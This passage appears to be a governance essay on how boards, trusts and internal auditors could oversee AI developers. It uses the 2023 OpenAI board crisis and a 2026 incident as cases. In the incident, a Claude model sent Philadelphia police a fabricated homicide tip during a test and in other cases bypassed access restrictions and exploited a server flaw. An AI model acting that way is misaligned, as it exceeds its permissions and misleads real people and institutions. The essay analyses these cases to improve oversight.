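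Both sides have a reasonable argument. A military can't easily depend on a supplier that may object to a lawful order, and elected civilians should decide how it fights. But a ministry that can blacklist a company for asking for limits can discourage other companies from asking. Because the courts split, this is poor evidence that the government clearly abused its power, though it does suggest strongly that a developer has reason to fear that power. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks this fear shaped Anthropic's draft bill, which would explain why the draft makes officials go to court first.

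The dispute was about buying AI, and the Pentagon did not misuse information from an inspection, but the dispute is still a good reason to keep inspectors separate from the department that buys the models. The FRONTIER Act does this by assigning inspections to the Commerce Department, although the Commerce Secretary answers to the same president as the Defense Secretary.

The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so verifiers would have little reason to examine how the government itself used a model. Yet Davidson and colleagues count heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to misuse one. The armed services committees and the Pentagon's inspector general would have to examine the government's use instead, and they would need enough technical staff to understand the models the military buys.

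## Using these designs for oversight by company boards

Under existing law, a company's directors can see its files, choose its chief executive, order employees to answer questions and cancel products. This gives an AI developer's directors more formal power over it than any American regulator has. But like defence ministers, they get most of their information from the people they supervise.

### Who can overrule management

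OpenAI began as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business that sells ChatGPT. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for not opposing the change.

The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which had criticised the original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement. The group noted that the Foundation can halt the release of a model, and that the company's directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions.

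The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, Jay Peters reported in the Verge in 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee. The Foundation also has access to the company's employees, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who do not sit on the company's board. The other directors can sit on both boards, so most of the people who can overrule the company's board may also be members of it. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that his committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but would not say whether it had ever done so.

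Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as five people with no financial stake in the company who select and remove a growing share of its directors. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the seven-member board in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board (Anthropic). The trustees also advise the board and management, but they cannot stop a release themselves and would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them.

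In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain the legal design they worked on as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it vote for directors and entitles it to notice of certain major corporate changes. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an ordinary board that shareholders elect, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sought a more independent legal structure for years, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

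| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The Foundation | The Trust chooses a majority, shareholders the rest | Shareholders, with two founders holding most votes |
| What information do the overseers get? | Briefings on safety tests, access to employees | Notice of major corporate changes, for the Trust | What the board requests from management |
| Do they have technical staff? | They can draw on the company's | None publicly identified | None publicly identified |
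| Who besides management can stop a release? | The Foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The board | The board |

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had clear legal authority to do so. The main reason they gave in their announcement was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

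By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. It had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it too. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors gave up their seats.

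OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay and work for his replacement. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a long dispute could have ruined that deal. The board published no evidence that might have changed their minds. Senators Goldwater and Nunn, by contrast, had a detailed staff study to support their position when they overruled a Secretary of Defense.

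Helen Toner, another of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had misinformed directors about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors had the same problem as Senator Rockefeller, who could not check what officials told him about surveillance. A law firm that OpenAI hired after the firing reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

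OpenAI then replaced most of the board, set up an anonymous hotline and created the safety committee. Altman was an original member of the committee but left in 2024. The 2025 concessions gave a role in oversight to the two attorneys general, who can go to court and do not depend on OpenAI's investors or staff.

The committee may find it easier to halt a release than to dismiss a chief executive. Few engineers would resign over a three-week delay, and the committee can end the delay once the company has fixed the problem. But a delay that let a rival take the lead for months could still cause a revolt like the one that brought Altman back.

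### An inspector inside the company

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers employ a permanent team of internal auditors, as banks have long done. These auditors would test whether the company's own controls work and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. The engineers who build a model would manage its risks, safety specialists would advise and challenge them, and the auditors would check both groups. In 2023 none of the leading developers seemed to have auditors doing this.

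Schuett expected auditors to find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. He warned that audits slow work down, that managers may come to control the auditors, and that the auditors may not be skilled enough to recognise a bad practice. He left open how a developer should set up the office and what its staff would do day to day.

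*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what the auditors should cover besides individual models, how much technical information they need, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should report. A company has less reason to keep secrets from employees than from an outside firm, but employees depend on the company for their careers. A small permanent team that brings in outsiders for particular inspections would be a reasonable compromise. The team would also help the company meet its duty to assess risks under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

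*Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law-review article on the OpenAI crisis, discusses a different remedy, a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. Such a committee could act on auditors' findings, but without auditors it would get most of its information from management.

### What boards could copy from military oversight

The directors should have their own technical staff, as Congress's defence committees do. Six or eight engineers could rerun important safety tests, read records of AI agents' actions, and tell the directors when managers leave something out of a summary. The board should set the engineers' pay, choose their head, and guarantee them the same access to models and records as the company's safety team. Borrowing the company's employees, as OpenAI's Foundation can, is weaker because those employees go back to working for the managers they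 have just assessed.

The internal inspector should report to both the chief executive and the board, much as the Pentagon's inspector general reports to the Secretary and Congress. The chief executive can fix most problems fastest, but should not be able to stop an inquiry or edit a report. The technical staff would advise directors on decisions such as whether to release a model, while the inspector would investigate whether people followed the company's rules. These jobs should be separate so that the inspector never has to judge a release he recommended.

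For urgent problems, a company could adapt the inspector general's seven-day letter. The inspector would write to the chief executive, who would have seven days to send the letter to the whole board, adding comments but changing nothing. A copy would go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee or to Anthropic's trustees. A letter about the chief executive would go straight to that committee or those trustees. Seven days is too long to leave a dangerous agent running, so the inspector should be able to suspend a test for 48 hours while managers and directors decide what to do.

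The company should give the board, and any foundation or trust above it, 30 days' notice and specific written reasons before removing the inspector. President Trump ignored a similar rule for inspectors general without penalty. A company can make its rule stronger by stating in the inspector's contract that a dismissal takes effect only after the 30 days. The inspector would keep full access during that time and could finish a report.

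Finally, people need a way to complain to someone outside management. Employees may not trust the anonymous internal channel that California requires, because the company runs it. An outside ombudsman could take complaints from employees, contractors and members of the public, and pass them to the inspector and the board without revealing names. The company would have to promise that confidentiality agreements do not cover such complaints. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing valuable shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press exposed it.

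### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. An automated test required it to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and one page had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

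Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid it to fill in forms.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, although the company's report dates this to 8 October. The police then searched their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026)). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

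Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the tip public on 9 October. It describes other cases in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some involved websites run by American government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases had minimal impact and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

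Suppose Anthropic had had an inspector and an urgent-letter rule. Suppose also that its employees had to tell the inspector of such an incident within a day and anyone affected within 72 hours, and that the inspector wrote to the chief executive the day he heard. The result would have depended mostly on when somebody noticed the tip.

| Who learns of the tip | What happened | New rules, tip found on 28 September | New rules, tip found on 19 July |
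|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Not applicable | By 29 September | By 20 July |
| Philadelphia police | 7 October | By 1 October | By 22 July |
| Board and Trust | Date not public | By 6 October | By 27 July |

The police would have heard six days sooner under the reporting rules alone, and 77 days sooner if the company had found the tip the next morning. As with the Medicare breach, most of the delay came before the company knew that anything had happened.

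An inspector could have shortened that delay by checking test records on a schedule, but reading a few at random would not have been enough. If one run in 10,000 sends a false form, an inspector who reads 500 runs has about a 5 percent chance of finding such a run. A program that searches every run for submitted forms would be much more likely to find it. An inspector who read the test's instructions beforehand might also have asked why the model needed to practise on live websites.

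Anthropic had already begun looking for bad behaviour in its tests after more serious incidents earlier in the year. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test or gain unexpected internet access, then alerts a person. The company also searched records of recent tests of unreleased models for escapes. Neither measure fits the Philadelphia case well, since Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and the test intentionally gave it internet access. An inspector would have helped most by asking what else could go wrong in a test connected to the internet.

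Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It also built new tools that blocked every case in the report in testing, according to Bot Mutiny. Passing a test on known cases is weak evidence that the tools will catch new ones, so the inspector should test them on cases their designers have not seen. Searching records works only if the models leave honest ones. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the earlier incidents.

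A pattern of models working around restrictions on government websites would justify an urgent letter to the board, but one false tip that ended up in a spam folder probably would not. The inspector would therefore need to see the incidents together, since separate teams might each treat their own as a minor mistake.

An outside complaints channel would not have helped in this case, because the police did not know about the tip, and nothing on the form connected it to Anthropic. Developers could make their agents identify the company and give a contact address whenever they send something to a real website. With that information, the website's operators could have complained the next day.

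### Shareholders and rules that companies can rewrite

Directors of an ordinary American company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and these duties can support safety as well as undermine it. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, noting that no board committee had been responsible for safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint an ombudsman for some of its safety staff.

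But the duty protects shareholders against losses to the company. Boeing's crashes cost it billions, while the false tip cost Anthropic's investors almost nothing. Directors of a public benefit corporation may give more weight to the interests of people outside the company, but those people generally can't sue if the directors ignore them.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general go further. Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all when they make safety and security decisions. Managers could easily evade this rule if they were able to label a release date a commercial decision instead of bringing it to the board as a safety one. The directors' own technical staff could help prevent this by deciding which releases raise a safety question.

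Another limit is that a company can withdraw its own commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. Critics said this showed that companies keep their promises only until doing so becomes costly.

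Anthropic replied that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would continue and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It can still choose to pause, and it also promised to disclose more, including a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little, but that argument also applied in 2023, when it made the promise. Any developer could use the same argument to drop almost any burdensome safeguard, so the company that benefits should not be the only judge of it. The policy let the board approve changes after consulting the Trust, whose appointees did not yet hold a majority of board seats. The trustees could advise against the change but had no veto.

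A company could put its oversight rules, including the inspector's access, the urgent letter and the 30 days' notice, in its charter and require a trust or foundation to consent to any change. This would make the rules harder to weaken. Alphabet and Meta have no such body, so their controlling shareholders could repeal the rules at any time. Anthropic has the Trust, but a large enough majority of shareholders could still override it. OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general are harder to undo, because the attorneys general are outside the company and can take it to court.
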